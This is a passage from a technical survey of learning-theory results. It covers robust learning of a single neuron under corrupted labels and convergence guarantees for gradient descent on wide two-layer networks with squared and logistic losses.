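The update without σ′ reappeared in work on statistical models in which the expected label is σ(v·x) for some unknown v. Kalai and Sastry, in *The Isotron Algorithm* (2009), combined it with isotonic regression, which fits the best increasing function in one dimension, and so learned the activation as well as the weights. Their guarantee required new training data at every step. Kakade, Kanade and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression*, removed this requirement. Their algorithm for a known activation, GLMtron, starts at w = 0 and repeats

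w ← w + (1/n) Σ (y_i − σ(w·x_i)) x_i.

This is gradient descent on the average matching loss with step size 1, although neither paper's analysis uses that loss.

The proof is a distance argument. Take the inner product of the gradient with w − v, and split each label into σ(v·x) and noise. The part without noise is the average of

(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))(w·x − v·x).

If σ never decreases and its slope is at most 1, the two factors never have opposite signs and the second is at least as large in magnitude as the first, so the average is at least the mean squared gap between the two neurons' outputs. In proxy convexity terms, this mean squared gap is g, and the noise contributes h. If the noise has mean zero at every input, its contribution shrinks as the number of examples grows, so each step brings w closer to v until the gap is small.

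Kakade and colleagues proved that, for inputs drawn from any distribution on the unit ball and labels between 0 and 1, some iterate has an expected squared loss within about ‖v‖/√n of the best possible, up to a logarithmic factor. A held-out set of examples is enough to find a good iterate.

### The price of corrupted labels

Adversarial corruption need not average out. Let the label be 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1. The first example contributes σ(w)²/2 − w to the matching loss and the second contributes σ(−w)²/2 + w. The linear terms cancel, leaving w²/2, so the minimiser is w = 0. This neuron outputs 0 on both examples and has an average squared loss of 1. A neuron with w = 1 or w = −1 fits one of the examples and has half that loss.

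The ratio can be much worse. If the label at x = 1 stays 1 but the other example becomes x = −10 with label 0.1, the linear terms cancel again and the minimiser is still w = 0. The squared losses add up to 1.01 there, but only 0.01 at w = 1. At w = 0, the error of 0.1 on the second example cancels the error of 1 on the first because the matching gradient multiplies each error by the input. Gradient descent on the squared loss avoids this from any positive start, because the factor σ′ removes the second example while the neuron is inactive on it. The gradient term that can revive an inactive neuron therefore also includes errors from inputs on which the best neuron is inactive.

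Conditions on the inputs can limit the damage. Write e = y − σ(v·x) for the difference between a label and the best neuron's output, so that E e² = OPT. Suppose that the inputs have variance 1 in every direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the vector E[e x], which is all that the corruption contributes to the gradient, has length at most √OPT. The full gradient is zero at the minimiser w of the matching loss, so there

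E[(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))(w·x − v·x)] ≤ √OPT · ‖w − v‖.

Suppose also that the left side is at least μ‖w − v‖² for some positive μ. Then ‖w − v‖ is at most √OPT/μ. For a ReLU, the root-mean-square gap between the two neurons' outputs is at most ‖w − v‖, so the squared loss of w is at most (1 + 1/μ)² · OPT.

For standard Gaussian inputs and a ReLU, μ is ½, which gives a bound of 9 · OPT. Whenever the inputs are symmetric about zero with unit variance in every direction, the expected matching loss is the quadratic ‖w‖²/4 − w·E[yx], which has its minimum at w = 2E[yx]. The example with label 1 at x = 1 and x = −1 meets these conditions and has E[yx] = 0, so its minimiser is 0.

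*Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee of this type for a much larger family of inputs. If the inputs have mean zero, unit variance in every direction and a log-concave density, the expected matching loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature in every direction is at least some positive constant. Log-concave densities include the Gaussian and the uniform density on a convex body. GLMtron then reaches a squared loss of O(OPT) + ε from d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier guarantee for an efficient algorithm was of order OPT^(2/3). For OPT = 0.0001, that is about 0.002, or roughly twenty times OPT, ignoring constants.

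### A local error bound in place of strong convexity

The argument above uses the lower bound μ‖w − v‖² only for differences from v. Strong convexity requires a similar bound between every pair of weight vectors, which is more than the proof needs. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023), in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, prove just the bound for v, with two assumptions on the inputs:

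- **Margin.** For some positive constants γ and λ, E[xxᵀ · 1{v·x ≥ γ‖v‖}] has no eigenvalue below λ. In other words, the inputs on which the best neuron is clearly active vary in every direction.
- **Tails.** In every direction, the probability of an input larger than r falls faster than r^(−4), with a bound of the form B/r^(4+ρ).

The margin assumption concerns only the direction of v. It allows discrete data, such as vectors whose entries are −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. It fails if the active inputs never vary in some direction, because the neuron's non-zero outputs then carry no information about the weights in that direction.

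The proof first replaces the labels by σ(v·x), so there is no corruption. Every term (σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))(w·x − v·x) is non-negative, so dropping some inputs can only lower the average, and the proof keeps only those in the margin region. If the current neuron is also active on such an input, a ReLU's term equals (w·x − v·x)². If the current neuron is inactive, the output gap is v·x, which is at least γ‖v‖, so the term is still a fixed fraction of (w·x − v·x)² unless w·x is hugely negative. The tail assumption makes that rare. Together, these facts give

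⟨gradient, w − v⟩ ≥ μ‖w − v‖²

for all w of length at most 2‖v‖, with μ of order λ²γρ/B for a ReLU. This is the local error bound, or sharpness. It implies that a small gradient is possible only near v.

Corruption weakens this inequality by at most a multiple of √OPT · ‖w − v‖. Outside a ball around v with radius of order √OPT/μ, at least half of the lower bound remains, so each step shrinks the distance to v by a constant factor. Inside the ball, the squared loss is already O(OPT). The number of steps therefore grows only with log(1/ε).

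The number of examples needed depends on the tails. For exponential or lighter tails, about d examples are enough, up to powers of log(1/ε), compared with d/ε² in the 2020 analysis. Fewer examples are needed because the variance of the gradient estimates also shrinks as w approaches v. For tails that fall like r^(−k) with k above 4, the number needed is about d · (1/ε)^(2/(k−4)), which is d/ε² for k = 5, d/ε for k = 6 and d/√ε for k = 8.

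The constant in O(OPT) can be large because it grows with B and 1/μ. In the example with inputs 1 and −10, half of the inputs have size 10, so a tail bound of the form B/r⁵ requires B to be at least 50,000. The theorem covers that distribution, but its guarantee is far too weak to be useful.

### Gradient descent on the squared loss itself

Practitioners usually keep the factor σ′. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, analysed ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss, started at w = 0, with bounded inputs and labels and a reference point v of length at most 1. For a ReLU and half the squared loss, the inner product of the gradient with w − v is at least g(w) − h, where

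- g(w) is the average of (σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))² over the examples, with zero in place of the square wherever w is inactive, and
- h is ‖w − v‖ times the largest input length times the root-mean-square error of v.

The distance argument shows that ‖w − v‖ stays at most 1 until g reaches its target, so h and the smallest g are both of order √OPT. The square root appears because the signal g is quadratic in the output gap, while the bound on the corruption is linear in the error of v. If OPT is 0.0001, then √OPT is 0.01, a hundred times larger.

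With a strictly increasing activation, the same method gives O(OPT). If the slope is at least c, the signal is at least a constant times (w·x − v·x)², which is large enough to offset the corruption term up to a multiple of the squared corruption. This fails for a ReLU, whose outputs at w·x = 0.1 and v·x = −3 differ by only 0.1, although the inputs differ by 3.1. For activations with slopes between c and 1, Frei and colleagues give a factor of 12/c³ + 2 in front of OPT. For a leaky ReLU, this factor is 98 when c = ½ and 12,002 when c = 0.1.

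Since g excludes the inputs on which a ReLU neuron is inactive, the theorem also assumes that the inputs are spread out, with density at least some positive constant near the origin in every two-dimensional projection. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Frei and colleagues cite a 2020 result of Yehudai and Shamir, who constructed inputs in the unit ball with labels that a ReLU neuron fits perfectly. On this data, randomly initialised gradient descent stays above a fixed positive loss with high probability. Corruption does not cause the failure, since OPT is zero, and GLMtron's guarantee covers the same data.

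Frei and colleagues could not tell whether the √OPT in their bound was a weakness of their proof or a real consequence of non-convexity. For Gaussian inputs, whose length is about √d, their bound was weaker still. It became √(d · OPT), which is 0.1 when d = 100 and OPT = 0.0001. Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2022) showed in *Agnostic Learning of General ReLU Activation Using Gradient Descent* that, for Gaussian inputs, the weakness was in the proof. They proved that gradient descent on the expected squared loss reaches O(OPT) + ε in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. The starting point is random and the guarantee holds with constant probability, so a user may have to run the algorithm several times. The result also covers neurons of the form σ(w·x + b), as long as the bias b of the best neuron is bounded.

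In *Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise via Gradient Descent*, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2022) extended the O(OPT) guarantee to all log-concave inputs with mean zero and unit variance in every direction, sometimes with a penalty term added to the squared loss. They showed that essentially all stationary points are approximately optimal. For a ReLU, the method again needs about d examples, up to powers of log(1/ε). A constant-factor guarantee therefore doesn't require the convex replacement when the inputs are well-behaved. The replacement does allow a simpler proof and weaker conditions on the data, which cover the discrete and heavy-tailed inputs that Wang and colleagues allow.

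### Why the guarantees stop at a constant factor

All of these bounds for corrupted labels are multiples of OPT. A bound of OPT + ε would be better, but it is probably out of reach for efficient algorithms, even with Gaussian inputs. Goel, Karmalkar and Klivans proved in 2019 that achieving it would be at least as hard as learning sparse parities with noise. In that problem, the label indicates whether an odd number of a few hidden input bits are 1, and a fraction of the labels are wrong. Researchers have long believed that no efficient algorithm solves it. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of later evidence, any algorithm that reaches OPT + ε on Gaussian inputs appears to need time d^(poly(1/ε)). Frei and Gu point out that the failure of standard gradient descent to reach OPT does not depend on any unproved assumption.

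Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of refuting random logical formulas, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best single-neuron loss within any constant factor on all data. *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) proves this even for improper learners, which may output any function. Earlier NP-hardness results applied only to proper learners, which must output a single neuron. Because the new result also covers training a wide two-layer network in place of the neuron, a theorem that guarantees a small error for such a network must restrict the inputs or the labels.

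For inputs with Gaussian-like tails, the 2020 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues also gives an improper algorithm that lowers the constant, reaching (1 + η)OPT + ε for any fixed η > 0. The algorithm first finds approximate weights with the matching loss. It then predicts zero where the neuron is clearly inactive, fits a linear function where the neuron is clearly active, and fits a polynomial in between. The running time grows roughly as d to the power 1/η³, an exponent of 8 for η = ½ and 1,000 for η = 0.1, so the improvement is mostly of theoretical interest.

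### Large biases and several groups

A very negative bias makes the problem harder because the neuron is then active only on rare inputs. For example, with one-dimensional Gaussian inputs and the neuron σ(x − 5), corrupting the labels by adding 0.000005 wherever x is negative still leaves the neuron's squared loss more than a thousand times smaller than that of the zero function. But the corruption reverses the sign of the correlation E[yx], because it contributes about −2.0 × 10⁻⁶ while the neuron contributes only about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The loss is much less affected because it squares the tiny errors.

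Guo and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals*, used examples like this to prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee O(OPT) for every bias if it uses the labels only through limited-precision averages of the form E[y · q(x)]. The gradients of both the squared loss and the matching loss depend on the labels only through averages of this form. Their own algorithm achieves O(OPT) + ε in polynomial time. It discards the examples with small labels, finds the direction in which the remaining inputs vary most, and refines this direction with a reweighted form of gradient descent. The lower bound does not apply to this algorithm because selecting examples by the size of their labels is not an average of the form E[y · q(x)].

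Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, consider data from K groups, such as different populations or sources of text, and seek one neuron that performs well under the worst weighting of the groups. Their algorithm alternates between improving the neuron and shifting weight towards the groups with high loss. It uses the squared loss and handles the non-convexity through sharpness. The margin assumption is stronger than that of Wang and colleagues, since it must hold in every group and for every weight vector, and the tails must be exponential or lighter. Under these assumptions, about d/ε² examples per group are enough, which matches the best possible rate for convex versions of the problem up to logarithmic factors.

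The benchmark in this guarantee is the loss of the best robust neuron v on its worst group. The algorithm's weights ŵ satisfy ‖ŵ − v‖² ≤ C · (worst-group loss of v) + ε, with a constant C that does not depend on d or K. If v has a loss of 0.01 on nine groups and 0.5 on a badly corrupted tenth, the bound is C · 0.5 + ε, so the one bad group weakens the guarantee for all ten.

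## Squared loss on a very wide network

A single neuron usually cannot fit its training data, so the guarantees for it are multiples of a positive OPT. A wide enough network can fit any labels if no two inputs are parallel, so OPT, redefined here as the lowest training loss over all choices of weights, is zero. Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent brings the training loss to zero exponentially fast for a two-layer ReLU network with the 1/√m factor. The loss is L = ½ Σ (u_i − y_i)², where u_i is the network's output on example i and y_i is the label. The hidden weights start as standard normal draws, the output weights stay fixed at random signs, the inputs have length 1, and the labels are bounded by a constant in absolute value.

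### From weights to predictions

The proof follows the vector of prediction errors, e = y − u, instead of the distance to a reference point. With K again the tangent kernel, gradient flow gives

de/dt = −Ke and d‖e‖²/dt = −2eᵀKe ≤ −2λ_min(K)‖e‖².

Here λ_min(K) is the smallest eigenvalue of K. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of K^∞, the limit of the initial kernel as the width grows. Du and colleagues proved that λ₀ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. If λ_min(K) stays above λ₀/2 throughout training, then

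‖e(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λ₀t) ‖e(0)‖².

Strong convexity gives this kind of decay. As a function of the outputs u, the loss is ½‖u − y‖², which has its minimum at y and curves equally in every direction. Gradient flow on u itself would move straight to y. The network's outputs move in the direction Ke instead of e, so their path can bend, but a positive smallest eigenvalue of K guarantees that the loss decreases whatever direction the error has.

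In the space of weights, a positive smallest eigenvalue gives the PL* inequality, but the loss is still not convex. Unlike a strongly convex function, which has a single minimiser, this loss has many, and the proof only has to show that gradient descent reaches one of them.

### Why the kernel hardly changes

K changes during training, and its smallest eigenvalue could fall to zero. With fixed output signs, the entry K_ij is x_i·x_j times the fraction of neurons active on both inputs, so K changes only when neurons switch on or off.

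**Small drift keeps the kernel stable.** Suppose no neuron has moved farther than R from its starting point. A neuron can have switched between active and inactive on input x_i only if |w_j·x_i| was at most R at the start. Since w_j·x_i starts as a standard normal number, this has probability at most about 0.8R. Each entry of K therefore changes by at most 1.6R on average, and the n² entries together by at most 1.6n²R. By Markov's inequality, the total change is at most 1.6n²R/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. If R = cδλ₀/n² for a small constant c, this bound is less than λ₀/4. The random choice of initial weights lowers λ_min(K) by at most another λ₀/4 once the width is of order (n²/λ₀²)log(n/δ), so λ_min(K) stays above λ₀/2.

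**A stable kernel gives fast decay.** This is the exponential bound above.

**Fast decay keeps the drift small.** Because of the 1/√m factor, each neuron moves at a speed of at most √(n/m)·‖e‖. Integrating the decaying error over all time bounds the total distance by

R′ = 2√n‖e(0)‖/(λ₀√m).

(The paper omits the factor of 2, which affects only the constant in the final width.)

The argument looks circular, since each statement relies on the one before it. To break the circle, consider the first moment at which some neuron reaches distance R. The kernel has been stable up to then, so the errors have decayed and the neuron has moved at most R′. If R′ is less than R, this is a contradiction, so no neuron ever gets that far. The condition R′ < R requires a width of order n⁵‖e(0)‖²/(λ₀⁴δ²). With probability at least 1 − δ, the initial squared error ‖e(0)‖² is at most of order n/δ, so a sufficient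 width is of order

n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

For gradient descent with step size η of order λ₀/n², the same width gives

‖e_k‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2)^k ‖e_0‖²

after k steps. Reducing the squared error by a factor 1/ε therefore takes about (n²/λ₀²)log(1/ε) steps, ignoring constants. A finite step can carry a neuron across its switching point, so the outputs no longer change exactly linearly within a step. The proof separates the few neurons that could switch within distance R from the rest and treats their contribution as a small perturbation.

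The required width is enormous even when λ₀ is ½, its upper limit because the diagonal entries of K^∞ are ½. For a thousand examples and δ = 0.1, the formula then gives 1.6 × 10²² neurons, before multiplying by the unknown constant. Du and colleagues observed the mechanism at much smaller widths, in networks trained on a thousand random inputs in a thousand dimensions with random labels. The wider networks trained faster, fewer of their neurons switched, and the largest movement of any neuron was smaller.

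### Nearly parallel inputs

For two unit inputs at an angle φ, K^∞ has ½ on the diagonal and c = cos φ · (π − φ)/(2π) off it. Its eigenvalues are ½ + c and ½ − c, so for angles up to 90 degrees, λ₀ = ½ − c.

| Angle between the inputs | λ₀ | λ₀⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1/2 | 16 |
| 60° | 1/3 | 81 |
| 10° | 0.035 | about 670,000 |
| 1° | 0.0029 | about 15 billion |

Reducing the angle from 90 to 10 degrees multiplies the required width by about 42,000. Nearly parallel inputs activate nearly the same neurons, so changing the weights affects both outputs in almost the same way, which makes the difference between them hard to train. At small angles λ₀ is roughly φ/(2π), so halving the angle multiplies λ₀⁻⁴ by about 16.

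Adding examples can only lower λ₀, so the closest pair in a dataset sets an upper limit on it. *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) gives a lower bound for inputs anywhere on the unit sphere. If all pairs are at least a distance s apart, the smallest eigenvalue is, with high probability, at least of order s² / (1 + d·log(1/s)/log d)³.

### Fewer neurons

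The exponent 6 comes partly from crude estimates. Du and colleagues bounded the change in the kernel by adding up the absolute changes in all its entries. If every entry changes by 0.001 and n is 1,000, this sum is 1,000, although no eigenvalue can change by more than 1. In *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Song and Yang (2019) used the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 1 in this example. Neurons can then move n times farther before the kernel becomes unstable, and the required width falls by a factor of n², to n⁴/λ₀⁴. Sharper probability bounds also replace the factor 1/δ³ with a power of log(n/δ). With further conditions on the data, including nearly orthogonal inputs, Song and Yang reached n²/λ₀⁴.

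The required width can be reduced further when the inputs are random vectors in d dimensions. The earlier proofs allow for all n examples moving a neuron in the same direction, but random inputs point in different directions, which limits their combined effect. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, used this to prove that a width of order n²/d is enough for smooth activations and n⁴/d³ for ReLUs, when n is between d and a constant multiple of d².

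Smooth activations need fewer neurons than ReLU because their gradients change gradually. If every neuron moves by a small distance R, the gradient of a smooth network's output changes by about R. In a ReLU network, about a fraction R of the neurons switch between active and inactive, which changes the gradient by about √R. For R = 0.0001, the ReLU network's gradient changes by about 0.01, a hundred times as much as the smooth network's.

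Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021), in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, lowered the requirement for smooth activations to about n^(3/2) parameters, or a width of n^(3/2)/d. They train both layers and bound the tangent kernel from below by the output weights' contribution. For ReLUs, Razborov (2022), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, reached n⁴/d⁴ (but never less than n) by separately analysing the cases where many neurons switch overall and where the switches are concentrated on a few examples.

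The next table compares these results for random inputs on the sphere, where λ₀ stays above a positive constant. The last column omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Activation | Trained layers | Sufficient width | Width for n = 10,000, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU | hidden | n⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Song and Yang | ReLU | hidden | n⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | hidden | n⁴/d³ | 10¹⁰ |
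| Razborov | ReLU | hidden or both | n⁴/d⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | smooth | hidden | n²/d | 10⁶ |
| Song and colleagues | smooth | both | n^(3/2)/d | 10⁴ |

A network with far fewer than n weights cannot fit n arbitrary labels, so the width must be at least of order n/d, which is 100 in this example. Razborov's experiments on synthetic data suggest that gradient descent succeeds almost down to that width. *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently* (2019) proves that simple algorithms can fit the data with only a constant factor more parameters than examples, but the result is for polynomial activations.

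Most of the extra width in the two-layer theorems serves to keep the tangent kernel stable during training, not to make it well conditioned at initialisation. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli proved in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) that the tangent kernel of a deep network can be well conditioned at initialisation with about as many parameters as examples.

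*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) calculates how wide the network must be. It proves the whole argument in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, for networks with tanh activations and both layers trained. For 16 examples in 8 dimensions and δ = 0.01, a width of about 2 × 10⁸ is enough to control the initial kernel. Keeping the kernel stable requires between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons, depending on the inputs, which is too many to build. The width needed for stability grows like n⁴/λ₀⁴, and the estimated λ₀ was only about 0.05 to 0.07.

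Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) obtained the smallest width in recent work, using a different argument, in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*. They proved that if the n training inputs are nearly orthogonal, 4·log(n/ε) ReLU neurons are enough for gradient flow to reach zero squared loss with probability at least 1 − ε. For 10,000 examples and ε = 0.01, that is 56 neurons. Gradient flow trains both layers, and the initial weights can have any overall scale as long as each output weight is at least as large as the length of its neuron's hidden weight vector.

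The proof replaces the stable kernel with a weaker condition. The loss keeps falling as long as every example has at least one active neuron whose output weight has the same sign as the label. At initialisation, a given neuron is active on a given example and has the matching sign with probability ¼. The chance that all m neurons fail for that example is (¾)^m, which is small enough to cover all n examples when m = 4·log(n/ε). The assumption on the initial sizes keeps the output weights from changing sign. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, training on the other examples hardly affects w_j·x_i, so each example keeps an active neuron. For exactly orthogonal inputs, a width of order log n is also necessary, since an example with no active neuron at the start never gets one. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) has the same requirement.

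However, random inputs are orthogonal enough for this theorem only when d is at least of order n². With 10,000 examples, d must be around a hundred million, so even a network with 56 neurons has billions of weights. The parameter count grows like n²·log n, which is more than Oymak and Soltanolkotabi or Song and colleagues need for smooth activations. Dana and colleagues leave open whether the argument can work with d of order n.

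Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, remove the requirement that the weights stay near their initial values. They add random noise to gradient flow, penalize large weights, and prove that the tangent kernel stays well conditioned with high probability even when the weights move far away. For smooth, bounded activations, the width must be about n²/λ₁² up to logarithms, where λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of a related kernel built from the neurons' outputs. The expected loss then falls exponentially to a floor that depends on the amount of noise. One term in this floor is n/(βλ₁), where a larger β means less noise. The required width grows in proportion to β, so a floor ten times lower requires a network at least ten times as wide. For two-layer networks, the loss goes to zero if the noise is eventually switched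 off.

All these results are for the squared loss. For the logistic loss, Ji and Telgarsky require a width only polylogarithmic in n, assuming a tangent margin.

### True labels and random labels

The width, the step size and the rate in Du and colleagues' theorem depend on the inputs, but only the size of the labels matters. The theorem therefore applies equally to photographs with correct labels and to the same photographs with labels chosen by coin flips. Gradient descent fits the training labels perfectly in both cases, but when the labels are coin flips, no predictor can do better than chance on new photographs. Convergence alone therefore does not show how well the network will predict on new data.

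Experiments support this. *A Comparative Analysis of the Optimization and Generalization Property* (2019), a paper on two-layer networks, trained networks of 10,000 neurons on 50 inputs with random labels, and the loss fell exponentially for all six sizes of initial output weights. Song and colleagues trained networks on MNIST images of handwritten digits, labelled by another trained network, and varied the initial size of the output weights relative to the hidden weights. Every network reached zero training error, but those that started with relatively larger output weights made fewer errors on new images.

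The labels do affect the speed of training. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that with small initial weights and a large enough width, the error after k steps of gradient descent is approximately

‖e_k‖ ≈ √( Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k) (v_i·y)² ),

where the λ_i and v_i are the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of K^∞. Each component of the label vector shrinks at its own rate. For two inputs 10 degrees apart, the eigenvalues are 0.965 and 0.035. If the two labels are equal, the label vector lies entirely along the fast eigenvector, and gradient flow reduces the error a hundredfold in about 4.8 units of time. If the labels are opposite, it takes about 132.

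Arora and colleagues computed these components for pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, random labels were spread almost evenly across the eigenvectors, and training on true labels was faster. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) gives one reason. When two inputs are separated by a small angle θ and the labels vary smoothly with the inputs, the kernel has a small eigenvalue of order θ, but the squared component of the labels along its eigenvector is only of order θ². So a tiny λ₀ slows training on smooth labels much less than the worst-case rate suggests.

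The same eigenvalues also determine how far the weights must move. If the linearised network starts with outputs of zero, gradient descent takes it to the nearest weights that fit the data, at a distance of √(yᵀK⁻¹y) from the start, where K is the initial kernel. This is the natural reference point for the kernel regime, and unlike λ₀ its distance depends on the labels. Arora and colleagues showed that a very wide network travels approximately the same distance. Networks that close to the starting point form a limited class of functions, and the size of the class controls the gap between training and test performance. For any loss between 0 and 1 that is zero on correct outputs and has slope at most 1, the expected loss on new data is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

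√( 2yᵀ(K^∞)⁻¹y / n ) + O( √( log(n/(λ₀δ)) / n ) ).

The width does not appear in this bound, and anyone can compute the main term from the training data before training. For independent random labels of ±1, the average of yᵀ(K^∞)⁻¹y is the sum of the inverse eigenvalues, which is at least 2n because the eigenvalues average ½. When yᵀ(K^∞)⁻¹y equals 2n, the main term is 2, so the bound is uninformative for a loss that never exceeds 1. If the labels are a linear function β·x with ‖β‖ = 1, then yᵀ(K^∞)⁻¹y is at most 9 for any n, and the main term is at most √(18/n), or 0.042 for 10,000 examples.

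Arora and colleagues also replaced a growing share of the true labels in the image datasets with random ones. The main term rose with the test error and almost matched its trend.

The theorem still needs small initial weights and a width polynomial in n, 1/λ₀ and 1/δ, though Arora and colleagues do not specify the exponent. It also gives a useful bound only for functions that the initial kernel represents well. Their result for β·x extends to the even powers (β·x)², (β·x)⁴ and so on, and to sums of these functions, but not to (β·x)³, because the only odd power in the expansion of K^∞ in x·x′ is the first. A wide network in the kernel regime can fit cubic labels on the training set, but this bound does not guarantee that it will predict them on new inputs.

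## Logistic loss on a wide network

For the squared loss, the theorems for wide ReLU networks require a width that grows as a power of the number of examples n. For the logistic loss, Ji and Telgarsky proved that a polylogarithmic width, of order ln(n/δ) + ln(1/ε)², is enough for gradient descent to reach an average training loss of ε with probability at least 1 − 3δ. They analysed the same network as Du and colleagues, but their assumption on the data uses the tangent margin γ instead of the smallest kernel eigenvalue λ₀. The width in their theorem also contains a factor of 1/γ⁸.

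### A margin in place of an eigenvalue

With the squared loss, the vector of prediction errors can point in any direction, so the kernel must be positive in every direction. With the logistic loss, each example's gradient term always pushes its output towards its label, with a strength −ℓ′(z_i) between 0 and 1. In *Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems*, Nitanda, Chinot and Suzuki (2019) showed that the kernel then only has to be positive on vectors whose entries have the signs of the labels. This condition holds whenever a single change to the weights raises all the margins.

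For an infinitely wide ReLU network, the condition is as follows. Let z be the random initial weight vector of one neuron, drawn from the standard normal distribution. The data have tangent margin γ > 0 if some function u assigns to each z a vector u(z) of length at most 1 such that, for every training example,

y_i · E[ (u(z)·x_i) · 1{z·x_i > 0} ] ≥ γ.

The indicator 1{z·x_i > 0} equals 1 when the neuron is active on x_i and 0 otherwise. A neuron that starts at z should move in the direction u(z) if its output weight is positive and in the opposite direction if negative. A neuron is active on a given input with probability ½, so γ cannot exceed ½.

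A positive λ₀ implies a positive tangent margin. Let c = (K^∞)⁻¹y and let u(z) be the sum of c_i x_i over the inputs on which z is active. The left side of the condition then equals 1 for every example. The length of u(z) is at most Σ|c_i| ≤ n/λ₀, so dividing u by n/λ₀ gives a margin of λ₀/n. Nitanda and colleagues proved the same relation for smooth activations.

The margin can be far larger than this. Two unit inputs one degree apart have λ₀ = 0.0029 whatever their labels. If the labels are equal, u(z) can always point towards the midpoint of the two inputs, and γ is almost ½. If the labels are opposite, the largest possible γ is about 0.007. Nearly parallel inputs are therefore a problem for the logistic loss only when their labels differ.

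The theorem sets

λ = (4/γ) · ( √(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε) ).

If the width m is at least 4096λ²/γ⁶ and the step size η is at most 1, then the average training loss over the first T = ⌈2λ²/(ηε)⌉ steps is at most ε.

### A new linear model at every step

The proof is a distance argument with a fixed reference point W̄, but it applies convexity to a different function at every step. Write W_t for all the hidden weights at step t. Now keep the set of active neurons for each input as it is at W_t, and let only the weights vary. This gives the network linearised at W_t:

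f_t(x; W) = (1/√m) Σ a_j (w_j·x) · 1{neuron j is active on x at W_t}.

A first-order approximation usually has a constant term as well. It is zero here because the ReLU is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying a neuron's weights by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

Let L(W) be the average logistic loss of the network and L_t(W) the average logistic loss of f_t. The substitute objective L_t is a convex function of a linear function, so it is convex in W. At W_t it has the same value and gradient as L, so a gradient step on L is also a gradient step on L_t. Convexity of L_t then gives

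⟨∇L(W_t), W_t − W̄⟩ ≥ L(W_t) − L_t(W̄).

This inequality holds for any width and any data, but it is useful only if L_t(W̄) is small. In the earlier two-neuron example at (1, 1), f_t is zero at x = −1 for every choice of weights, so L_t(W̄) is at least ½ ln 2, or about 0.347, for every reference point.

For this network, the squared gradient norm is at most L(W_t). With η ≤ 1, the expansion of the squared distance therefore becomes

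ηL(W_t) ≤ ‖W_t − W̄‖² − ‖W_(t+1) − W̄‖² + 2ηL_t(W̄).

Adding this up over T steps gives

average of L(W_t) ≤ ‖W_0 − W̄‖²/(ηT) + 2 · average of L_t(W̄).

It remains to find one W̄ near the starting point that has a small loss under all T linear models. Because the network is homogeneous, these models have no constant term, and f_t(x; W̄) depends on W_t only through which neurons are active. It is therefore enough to count how many neurons switch on or off.

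### The reference point

The reference point is W̄ = W_0 + λU, where neuron j's part of U is a_j u(w_j)/√m and w_j is its initial weight vector. U has norm at most 1, so W̄ is within λ of W_0. In the network linearised at W_0, moving by U raises the margin of example i by an average of m independent terms, each between −1 and 1, with expectation at least γ. If the network is wide, moving by λU therefore raises every margin by almost λγ.

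Later linear models differ from the initial one because some neurons switch between active and inactive. Let r = 4λ/(γ√m), and suppose that no neuron has moved farther than r. As in the proof for the squared loss, a neuron can have switched on x_i only if |w_j·x_i| was at most r at the start. At the smallest width that the theorem allows, r equals γ²/16. With high probability, at most a fraction γ²/8 of the neurons can then have switched on any one example. The margin of W̄ under f_t is at least λγ minus three amounts:

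- at most λγ/4, for the random draw of the neurons and the effect of switching on λU;
- at most λγ/2, for the effect of switching on the initial weights W_0;
- at most √(2 ln(4n/δ)), because the initial output may have the wrong sign.

The choice of λ leaves a margin of at least ln(4/ε). The logistic loss at margin z is at most e^(−z), so L_t(W̄) is at most ε/4. For example, with n = 1,000, δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, λ is about 351 and λγ is 35.1. The three amounts subtracted from λγ are at most 8.8, 17.5 and 5.1, so the margin is at least about 3.7 and the loss is at most 0.025.

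### Why no neuron moves far

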